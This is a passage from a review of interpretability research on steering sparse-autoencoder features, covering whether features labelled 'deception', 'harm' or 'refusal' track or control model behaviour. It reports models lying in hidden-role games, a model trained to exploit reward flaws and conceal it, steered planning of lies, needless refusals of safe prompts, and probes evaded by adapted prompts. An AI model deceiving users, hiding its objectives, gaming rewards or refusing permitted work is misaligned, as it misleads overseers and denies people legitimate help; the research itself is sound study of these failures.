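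In the OLMo experiment, a random direction lowered the "SOCIAL" outcome by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 points at 32. The direction under test had a much larger effect. At a strength of 16, the outcome was 24 points higher than with the random direction when the researchers added the tested direction, and 18 points lower when they subtracted it. Other experiments have found almost no random effect. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates a model's activity within a plane to control refusal, completely random planes had little or no effect in five of six models. Because the random effect varies between experiments, researchers have to measure it each time.

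The comparison needs several random features, since any one could be unusually weak or strong. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) used 32 random selections of features in Gemma 2 2B, which gives a range of success rates to compare with. For a single candidate on Neuronpedia, random features from the same SAE are a fairer comparison than arbitrary directions, because they too are directions that often appear in the model's activity.

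Replies vary even without steering, so a demonstration needs many samples. In the blog post *Changing How an AI Thinks, From the Inside*, a hobbyist amplified a cooking feature in a one-billion-parameter Gemma model and asked whether it would rather live in Italy or South Africa. The default model chose Italy for its history and landscapes, and the steered model chose South Africa for its food. The mention of food suggests that steering had an effect, but one reply from each model can't show that it changed the choice of country. The hobbyist also reported that steering with a San Francisco feature did almost nothing. Failures like this are worth publishing because they let readers see how many attempts were needed to get a success.

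Suppose guilt appears in 20 per cent of default replies and 40 per cent of steered ones. With ten replies of each kind, the difference is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 of each, the difference is more than three times its standard error.

Raters should not know which replies were steered, since someone who expects guilt may read it into an ordinary apology. A language model can do the rating, but a person should check a sample of its ratings. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the model rating their replies gave a concept rating of 0 to several that closely matched a feature's label.

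A test of one guilt feature could include all of these controls:

| Control | Design | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Ten from the same SAE, steered equally hard | Any strong push has this effect |
| Several strengths | Five, from no visible change to broken text | The effect depends on one lucky setting |
| Many samples | 20 prompts, fixed before the test | Replies vary this much anyway |
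| Blind rating | Shuffled replies with the settings hidden | The rater sees what they expect |
| Fluency check | A separate rating for every reply | The behaviour changed because the text broke down |

The prompts should include some where guilt would be out of place, such as a request for a recipe. The raters should score talk about guilt separately from the model's own expressions of guilt. With 11 features, five strengths and 20 prompts, the test needs 1,100 steered replies. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, so a script could collect them in under five hours.

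## Are features labelled "deception" active when a model lies?

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported features for lying, secrecy and power-seeking in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper warned against inferring too much from this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A feature for lying is good evidence only that the model knows about lies. That November, Johnny Lin said in MIT Technology Review's *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's "mind"* (2024) that finding deception in a model and banning it had not worked.

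Later studies mostly agree with Lin. Features with labels about deception were often inactive while a model lied, and turning them down rarely made the model honest. A model's activity seems to contain information about whether it is lying, but searching for the word "deception" is a poor way to find it.

### Talk of deception and acts of deception

The label "deception" would fit a feature that is active on talk of deception as well as one that is active when the model itself states something it has reason to think false. Suppose a model plays a suspect in a detective game, and the prompt tells it where it was during a theft:

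| Fact in the prompt | The model's statement | Feature for talk of deception | Feature for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was in the kitchen | I was in the kitchen. | inactive | inactive |
| It was in the vault | I was in the kitchen. | inactive | active |
| It was in the kitchen | Somebody here is lying to us. | active | inactive |
| It was in the vault | Somebody here is lying to us, but I was in the kitchen. | active | active |

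The top two rows are the best test because they have the same statement and differ only in the facts. Most lies are like the one in the second row, since liars don't usually mention lying.

Automatic labelling can't easily tell the two kinds of feature apart, because the example texts are mostly about other people's deceit. Claude wasn't deceiving anyone when it read the strongest examples for the Anthropic feature labelled "treacherous turns", which include a complaint about companies that win users over and then bring in advertising, and a warning that prosecutors needn't keep their promises.

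Steering can show whether such a feature affects behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues raised a secrecy feature to five times its highest recorded activity, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can cause Claude to plan a lie, but not that it is active when Claude lies without steering.

The researchers also examined one false statement that Claude made unprompted. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed that it had, though a model can't do this while the word is still in the conversation. Just before the reply, the researchers noticed a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate reply. This is only one prompt, but it shows that searching the labels for "lying" can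 miss a relevant feature, such as the one for conflict.

### A game that rewards lying

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether features labelled "deception" were active while models told clear lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden faction tries to get its leader elected. The four independent researchers had no computing budget, so they used free credits and subscriptions they already had.

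The prompt gives the model a transcript of five finished rounds and the role of Fascist Leader. In the sixth round, the model is a candidate for president, and the other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the new president can pardon offenders. The Fascists win the game if their leader wins the vote, so an honest answer probably means losing.

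All 38 models lied at least once, but this is a low bar, since a model that lies in a fifth of its games has an 89 per cent chance of lying at least once in ten. Grok 3, for example, lied in only two of its ten games. The samples ranged from 2 to 30 games per model, and the researchers lost some records when a chat service closed. The prompt also tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the results show that models lie when a prompt encourages it, but can't show whether they would lie spontaneously, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. The game is still well designed for testing features, because the prompt states the model's role and the model then claims a different one.

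The researchers chose Gemma Scope features by searching for keywords such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood", and consulted their pages on Neuronpedia. They name five:

| Feature | Label | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | mostly inactive |
| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | mostly inactive |
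| 6442 | deception and manipulation | mostly inactive |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | mostly inactive |

The last four features were also inactive on selected examples from an earlier study, in which a model acting as a stockbroker hides its insider trading from its managers.

The activity of feature 5665 may have had little to do with lying. The game involves secret roles and loyalties, so a secrecy feature could be just as active when the model plays a Liberal and tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how active the feature was during honest speeches, so their results can't rule this out.

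The inactivity of the other features is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't separate the prompt from the model's speech. The prompt describes a game of "trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and quotes a law against deception in speeches, so a feature for talk of deception should be active on those words. If feature 14971 was active there and inactive during the speech, it may well be a topic feature with an accurate label. If it was inactive even on the word "deception", the label is wrong or the feature misses many relevant texts. A visitor could check this by pasting the prompt and the speech into the feature's test box and reading the activity token by token.

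An appendix makes the result less certain. Under a heading about activation patterns, it lists features 14971, 1741 and 5665 as "consistently flagged", although the main text describes the first two as dormant. The preceding sentence is about the keyword search, so "flagged" may mean only that the search kept returning these features. The paper doesn't give their activation values, which would settle the question. It also lists the feature numbers without their layers, and the same number refers to a different feature at every layer.

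### Turning down a hundred features

DeLeeuw and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B using an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. They call this SAE "LlamaScope", but it is unrelated to Fudan University's Llama Scope, which covers Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's interface had a slider for each feature, from −1 (full suppression) to +1 (maximum). Goodfire has since retired the interface, so repeating the experiment requires loading the SAE into other software.

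They replaced the political parties with snails and slugs, made the model the leader of the slugs, and adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features, with labels concerning deception, scheming, concealment and identity, among other things. The model kept claiming to be a snail. It lied with the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either −1 or +1. Some settings changed the wording of the lie, and others, especially for identity features, reduced the output to loops such as "I am is".

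When DeLeeuw and colleagues turned down a feature labelled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", the model stopped mentioning bananas, as expected. They conclude that the deception labels may be inaccurate, or that lying may depend on computations too widely spread for any one feature to capture. But the banana test checked whether the model mentioned a subject, while the deception test checked whether it lied. A fair comparison would test whether suppressing the "tactical deception" feature stops the model from writing about tactical deception. If it does, the label is as good as the banana label, and the feature isn't what makes the model lie.

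They found three exceptions:

1. Fully suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it also badly damaged the text.
2. Turning "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" all the way up produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
3. Turning "People falling for deception or trickery" all the way up made the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

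The three-feature result may have occurred because the model could no longer play the game, and so couldn't lie in it. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest another possibility, that lying and playing the game are so closely linked in the model that removing one removes the other. The feature that produced the apologies has a label about grammar, so a search for "honesty" wouldn't find it. Only the trickery feature both has a label about deception and changed honesty in the direction the label suggests, and that label is about the victims of trickery. With more than 100 features tried, a few such results could easily occur by chance. The model they came from is also uncertain, because the appendix lists them under the Gemma Scope analysis, but the settings match Goodfire's sliders.

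The experiment could also have missed moderate effects. The paper doesn't give the number of replies for each feature. If suppressing a feature reduced lying from 100 to 70 per cent, three replies would still all be lies about a third of the time. The experiment does show that none of the tested features worked as a simple off switch for lying.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success with insider trading. They wrote 149 prompts from the earlier study's materials and sorted a Llama 70B model's responses by whether it made the trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. They then ranked SAE features by how much their average activity differed between trading and refusing. The trading and refusing responses formed clear clusters. But the top features in the smaller Llama 8B model were "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions"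 and "Trade execution code patterns". Features like these could separate any texts that involve placing an order from texts that don't. The stockbroker's deception comes later, when it hides the reason for the trade. The experiment didn't compare honest reports with dishonest ones.

### Impostors and liars

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested features from Goodfire's SAEs in another game of hidden roles. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks on a spaceship, while two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. The players are language models that are given the rules but no advice on how to deceive.

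The researchers chose features by comparing the model's activity on a set of factual questions when the prompt told it to pretend to be honest and when it told it to pretend to be dishonest. This is better than a keyword search because it starts from the model's behaviour. They then used AUROC to measure how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates. AUROC is the chance that a random impostor output activates the feature more strongly than a random crewmate output, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

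| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

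Three other honesty features also scored exactly 0.500, the score a feature would get if it were never active in the game. The lowest score, 0.182, is quite informative, since reversing the feature would raise it to 0.818. This feature was more active for crewmates than for impostors, so using it as a lie detector would tend to flag the honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to the analysis of deception rather than to deception itself, which makes sense because crewmates have to work out who is lying.

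The two high scores look like a success for labelled features, but the test compared roles and not statements. Suppose a feature were active on every lie and on nothing else, and impostors lied in a share p of their outputs while crewmates never lied. Each lie would beat every crewmate output, and everything else would tie:

AUROC = p + (1 − p) / 2 = (1 + p) / 2

If impostors lied in 30 per cent of their outputs, this perfect lie feature would score only 0.65. For it to score 0.967, they would have to lie in 93 per cent. They probably lie less often than that, because they sometimes tell the truth to gain trust, and many of their outputs are moves around the ship. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed more than a million tokens of dialogue from 1,100 games of Among Us and found that agents deceived mainly by being evasive and rarely told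 outright lies.

So the best features probably track something broader than lying. They could track the intention to mislead, which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso count as deception even when every statement is true. They could also track the impostor role itself. In a sample output, an impostor begins its notes by writing that it is an impostor who wants to eliminate crewmates without being caught, and a feature could respond to that sentence alone. The researchers warn that detection might work for such uninteresting reasons.

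Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to make impostors more honest by steering several features at various strengths. Weak steering changed nothing, and strong steering produced nonsense. With the top honesty feature turned up, an impostor announced "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" and promised to "HONESTLY state" its actions, while writing in its notes that it might figure out who the other impostor was. The steering had added the word "honesty" to the text without making the player honest. They did this by hand, with $30 of Goodfire credits, and did not report how often impostors lied before and after steering.

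### Two steering results that seem to disagree

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), deception features in Llama 3.3 70B did appear to affect honesty. The researchers used the same Goodfire interface, and one of their features was "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", which had not stopped the lies about snails and slugs. In each trial, they adjusted two to four deception or role-play features together and tested the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. Scores were higher with the features turned down in 28 of 29 subject categories.

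This result is not necessarily at odds with the other two games, because an average over 817 questions can reveal a partial effect that a handful of game speeches would miss. But Berg and colleagues report scores for the two steered conditions and not for the unsteered model. If the unsteered model also scores about 0.44, turning the features down didn't improve the answers, and turning them up made them worse. Steering random features equally strongly would show whether any strong steering lowers the score.

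A wrong answer on TruthfulQA may also be a mistake rather than a lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave a model the beginnings of false answers and let it continue. After "If you cross your eyes for too long, they will", the model wrote that they would get tired and sore, avoiding the myth that they get stuck. The researchers concluded that the model was still trying to answer truthfully, and that this is why their detectors for deliberate dishonesty didn't work on TruthfulQA.

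Berg and colleagues mainly studied whether models claim to be conscious. When prompted to focus on its own focus, the model claimed to be conscious in 96 per cent of trials with the deception features turned down and in 16 per cent with them turned up. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. But nobody knows whether the model is conscious, so these trials can't show whether the features control lying.

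*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports a stronger effect in Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. The study used transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes, from a software library by Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Each of the 100 prompts contained a secret word, an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user's request for it. Turning down ten features for secrecy and deception made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously kept it hidden.

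Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information on instruction, so a reply such as "I can't tell you that" counts as deceptive, though most people would call it discretion. They also chose their 112 features because steering them changed the model's answer, so it is unsurprising that steering the ten most common ones changed it again. The control groups came from the same list, so they can't show what effect features with unrelated labels would have had.

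Their formula multiplies a feature's activity x by a strength of 5 and subtracts the result:

x − 5x = −4x

This pushes the feature well below zero, so "turning down" does more than switch it off. The opposite setting gives 6x. It made the model conceal the word in 21 per cent of the cases where the model had previously revealed it, but reveal the word in half of the cases where the model had previously concealed it. If these features simply controlled secrecy, turning them up shouldn't make the model reveal the word so often. Strong steering in either direction may work partly by making the model worse at following the instruction to keep the word hidden.

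### Concealment and confession

A 2026 LessWrong post looked for any feature, regardless of label, that distinguished replies concealing a model's objective from replies admitting it. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. A public dataset contains 3,573 pairs of replies, with one reply of each kind to the same prompt. The author ran each reply through the model, averaged the activity at layer 50 and compared the pairs on all 65,536 features of a public SAE.

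The author corrected for the number of comparisons, which lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00000076. Forty-three features met this threshold, and all were more active on concealment. One of the five examples in the post, feature 4028, doesn't meet it, with a p-value of about 0.0000045, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on that feature.

The author read the strongest examples for two of the features. One was often active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and the other on replies that begin by praising the question. These are ways of dodging a question, but an honest model could use them too. Searching feature labels for "deception" would probably miss both features, although they separate concealment from confession in this dataset.

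The test also had the model read replies from a dataset, without the preceding conversations, so the model itself wasn't lying. When the author included the full conversations, the difference disappeared. So most of the 43 features may only distinguish two styles of text.

The strongest evidence that feature 33404 reflects more than style comes from a comparison with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which hadn't learnt to hide anything. The feature's activity barely differed between the two kinds of reply in the ordinary model but differed clearly in the trained one. The texts were the same, so the training must have changed how the model processed them. However, the dataset appears to be the one that taught the model to conceal its objective, so the feature might reflect familiarity with those replies. New replies that the model writes itself would be a better test, as would steering, which the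 author didn't try. A feature labelled "deception" that behaved like 33404 would still be much more interesting than one equally active in both models.

### What trained detectors can and cannot find

SAE features can still carry information about deception, despite the poor record of features labelled for it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared classifiers trained on the features of a Gemma 2 27B SAE with classifiers trained on the model's raw activity. The SAE classifiers detected deception about equally well or slightly worse in most tests, and somewhat better in some tests where the model was under pressure to cause harm. A classifier can combine many features and weight each one, whereas a visitor to Neuronpedia usually looks at one feature at a time and chooses it by a label that nobody has checked against lies.

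A model's activity can also reveal more than its text does. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the activity of models in a large collection of true and false statements. They then applied it to two specially trained models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one honestly and the other lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials. This is close to the comparison in the top two rows of the detective table, and a labelled feature would need to pass a similar test before anyone could call it a lying feature. The two models' different training might have helped the detector, but it had learnt from other examples, so the difference would have to resemble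 lying.

Other detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), researchers working with Anthropic collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations that can lead models to lie, then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one task worked well on deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. The detectors seem to have learnt what particular lies look like. A feature label based on a few passages about dishonest people is therefore unlikely to identify a general lie detector, since even training on thousands of labelled lies doesn't guarantee one.

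The examples were hard to classify. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review candidate lies with access to the correct answers, about a quarter of the labels changed. Hopkins and colleagues draw on Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), who doubt that researchers can reliably tell which false statements are strategic deception. A model that agrees with a user's mistake may be reacting to a cue, much as a stick insect misleads birds without planning to. A prompt can also change what a model believes, or lead it to play a character who believes something else, so an apparent lie may be a sincere statement or part of a role.

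This objection applies to the game with the snails and slugs. Someone who bluffs at poker isn't usually called a liar, and a model that has been told to play ruthlessly might represent its false claim as a move in a game. Its deception features could then be inactive even if their labels are accurate. Berg and colleagues' list includes a feature that could help test this, labelled "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". If it is active during the false speeches and the deception features are not, the labels may be better than the experiment suggests. The next step would be to check whether the same deception features are active when a model lies outside any game, for example by falsely claiming that it ran a test the user had asked for.

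## Do harm, refusal and harmful-persona features hold up in controlled studies?

Features for harm, refusal and harmful characters have a better record in controlled studies than features labelled "deception". Turning up some refusal features makes models refuse more often, and turning up some character features makes a polite assistant propose cruelty, while turning up random features rarely does either. But researchers found nearly all of the harm, refusal and character features by comparing a model's activity in different situations, not by searching labels. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) did use labels to narrow down candidate features, but about four in five of the remaining candidates failed to make a model misbehave.

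Most of the evidence supports the claim that changing a feature's strength changes behaviour. There is some evidence that these features are active when the model itself refuses or misbehaves, and much less evidence that their labels are accurate.

### Recognising, declining and producing harm

The word "harm" in a label could refer to a harmful request, a refusal or a harmful reply. The long label of feature 91636, for example, covers both harmful requests and refusals. Separating the three requires examples in which the request and the reply vary independently:

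| Request | Reply | Feature for harmful requests | Feature for refusing | Feature for harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I scare my neighbour into moving out? | Refuses | active | active | inactive |
| How can I scare my neighbour into moving out? | Suggests threats | active | inactive | active |
| How can I welcome a new neighbour? | Refuses | inactive | active | inactive |
| How can I welcome a new neighbour? | Suggests robbing them | inactive | inactive | active |

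Many experiments compare only harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks features by how much more often they are active on the refused requests than on the answered ones. Here harm and refusal always occur together, so a feature for harmful requests could rank as high as a feature for refusing. The ranking can identify candidate features, but distinguishing the two kinds requires a further test of what each feature does.

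### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate harm features from refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Because they distrusted labels, they selected features by their estimated effect on the reply, separately for seven categories of harmful request. They counted the features selected in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features and the rest as harm features. They reasoned that refusals look much the same whatever their subject, while requests about drugs and violence differ in content.

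Changing these features weakened refusals, and changing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, far more than changing random features did. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour and that recognising harm comes before refusing. Harm features tended to activate on words such as "bomb", while refusal features peaked on the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. A visitor who tests a refusal feature on a sentence without the chat formatting could easily miss its main activity.

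Yeo and colleagues then looked at harmful requests that had been reworded to seem innocent. They compared each one with a plain version that the model refused, and measured how much lower the features' activity was on the disguised version:

| Model | Features | Drop when the model answered | Drop when the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 2B | harm | 49% | 30% |
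| Llama 3.1 8B | refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | harm | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal features were much less active when the model went on to answer. They seem to track whether the model is about to refuse, which a label based on example texts can't establish. Llama's harm features hardly changed, so Llama apparently still detected the harm when it answered. The result for Gemma is less clear, because the activity of its harm features also fell by about half.

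The division into two sets is rough, though, because a feature for harm in general would be relevant to all seven categories and so would count as a refusal feature. Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the selected features had no obvious connection to harm or refusal.

### Whether a model refuses, and how

In November 2026, Khindkar and Povarova ran the opposite test in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, checking whether features could cause refusals where none belonged. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 20. One set of 250 features was more active on harmful requests than on ordinary questions. Another 250 were more active on questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", which Gemma also tends to refuse.

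Khindkar and Povarova raised each set of features to its usual level for its category while Gemma answered 50 harmless questions. The harm set produced eight refusals and the self-reference set produced seven, while random features produced none in 150 trials. The two sets also produced differently worded refusals. With the harm set, Gemma declined to explain how to learn Spanish because this was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". With the self-reference set, it replied that a language model can't personally learn things.

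The random control makes this convincing evidence of an effect, but the effect is weak, since 250 features together changed only about one reply in seven. The result also provides little evidence about any single feature a visitor might open.

Khindkar and Povarova calculated the average difference in Gemma's activity between harmful and ordinary prompts, without using the SAE, and added it to the model's activity while Gemma answered questions about itself. The frequency of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while adding a random direction of the same size produced at most 2.16. Gemma mostly refused either way. Steering with a feature labelled "refusal" could likewise change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses.

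Counting refusal phrases can also give wrong results when steering is strong. Khan and colleagues compared such a count with an independent judge on samples in which half the replies were refusals. The two agreed on 60 per cent of replies at a steering strength of 10 and on 50 per cent, no better than chance, at a strength of 20. At 20, much of the text had become repetitive. At lower strengths, the count mainly missed refusals that used no stock phrase.

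### The price of more refusals

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what else changes when a single refusal feature is amplified. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and recorded which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers amplified these candidates one at a time on 250 varied prompts, and feature 22373 increased refusals most consistently.

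The main test held this feature at a fixed activity of 10 or 12. Wild Guard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them disguised. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option questions, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
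| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering clearly made the model refuse more, but it didn't make it better at deciding when to refuse. The rate of justified refusals exceeded the rate of needless ones by 52 percentage points without steering, 50 at a strength of 10 and 28 at a strength of 12. Going from 10 to 12 raised the rate of justified refusals by about 5 points and the rate of needless ones by 28.

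The loss of general ability is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the scores fell because the steered model got questions wrong. At a steering strength of 12, its MMLU score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and it chose option C much more often than any other.

Steering Phi-3 Mini with feature 216, which makes it talk about Western philosophy, could lower benchmark scores even more than steering with the refusal feature. One steered answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore probably comes from steering strongly with a single feature, not from a special link between safety and knowledge.

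In conversations that worked towards a harmful request over several turns, attacks succeeded 56 per cent of the time without steering, 33 per cent with the feature at 12, and 29 per cent with the safety instruction. The instruction left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, but it made the model refuse 55 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Steering at 10 made the model refuse 36 per cent of them.

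A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rose from 60 to 80 per cent, refusals of safe ones rose from 3 to 12 per cent, and the MMLU score fell from 68 to 59 per cent. The study as a whole is strong evidence that a feature can change refusal, but "refusal" would be an incomplete description of feature 22373. A demonstration that used only dangerous requests would not show the drop in arithmetic performance.

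### Less harmful text is not the same as a refusal

Steering features can also make replies less harmful without making the model refuse. *REINS* (2026) reports that existing SAE steering methods reduced harmful continuations in the 2- and 4-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3.5, but often failed to produce a reliable refusal. Base models may never have learnt a standard way to refuse, so the gap could be smaller in an assistant model. The result is still a reason not to use a drop in harmfulness as a measure of refusal.

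*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) found that changing SAE features could make GPT-2 and Gemma less toxic. Switching the features off reduced toxicity moderately, and steering against them reduced it more as the strength increased. In one Gemma comparison, steering at layer 20 lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, but two methods that don't use SAEs, LM-Steer and DPO, lowered it more. These results also support a claim about the features' effects on output, but they don't show that the features recognise a toxic request.

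### Harmful intent and the simple probe

Recognition was the subject of a 2025 experiment by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They wanted to detect whether a user intends harm, regardless of whether the model refuses. Their main comparison was with a linear probe, which gives the model's activity h a score:

score = w · h + c

Like a feature, the probe has a single direction, w. But researchers fit w and the constant c to prompts labeled harmful or harmless, while an SAE learns its directions without labels.

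The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the probes worked best at layer 20. The training set had 4,046 prompts, including harmful prompts inside jailbreaks and alarming text inside harmless instructions, such as a request to count the words in the text. Another 3,850 prompts tested the detectors on new sources, jailbreaks and harmless instructions.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature couldn't properly separate even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features could, and they also did well on similar new prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE features to generalize better than the probe, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

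Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap, and the best single feature then came close to the probe in some cases. The SAEs also seem to lose relevant information. A probe scored lower on unfamiliar data when it used the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, by 0.048 with Gemma Scope and 0.039 with the fine-tuned version.

One explanation Smith and colleagues offer is that harmful intent is a loose mixture of many concepts, so even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it. Another is that the model has a clear concept of harmful intent, but the SAE misses it or splits it badly. In either case, a Gemma Scope feature labelled "harmful requests" probably detects them less reliably than the label suggests. The experiment doesn't rule out the existence of harm features, but it is evidence against relying on one of them to recognise harm.

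The features did have one practical use, which was to reveal formatting differences between the two training datasets. One of the features that best separated the datasets responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the probe also benefited from the SAEs.

Yeo and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, but the two teams defined the correct answer differently. In Yeo and colleagues' test, a classifier that used only refusal features had an average accuracy of 0.86 in Gemma and 0.75 in Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for a linear probe. They tested disguised harmful requests that the model had answered, and they marked "harmless" as correct. Llama's probe called 97 per cent of these requests harmful, which lowered its score but would be an excellent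 result for a detector of harmful intent. The refusal features were better at tracking whether the model refused, which is a different task from detecting harmful intent.

Other studies mostly support Google DeepMind's conclusions about probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, found that SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but that adding them to simpler methods did not consistently improve results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and found linear probes about as robust as classifiers that use much more compute. However, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts blocked none of 300 that had been adapted to evade defences.

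Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploration. It also recommended fine-tuning SAEs on chat data, a method Gemma Scope 2 later used.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best-known result about a harmful feature concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field can become malicious in general, even when the request is harmless. When OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank.

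Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features. They left interpretation until last:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts, before and after the bad training.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered with each of these and selected the ten that controlled misbehaviour best, while allowing no more than 10 per cent incoherent replies.
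4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most strongly, and then named them.

The strongest was feature 10, numbered for having the tenth-largest rise in activity. It responds most to speech by morally questionable characters, and also to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained models.

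The researchers picked the top ten of 1,000 candidates, so some apparent successes in one direction could have been luck. The opposite effect in separately trained models makes that unlikely for feature 10. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, the activity rose with as little as 5 per cent bad data, a level at which their tests detected no misbehaviour. There is therefore evidence that the feature affects conduct and is more active in models that behave badly.

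The feature's name is less well supported. Turning the feature up produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. Sarcasm was a common theme among the ten features, which also included one for scathing reviews that few people searching for "evil" would have tried.

Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could grade it, and the training that caused it was short.

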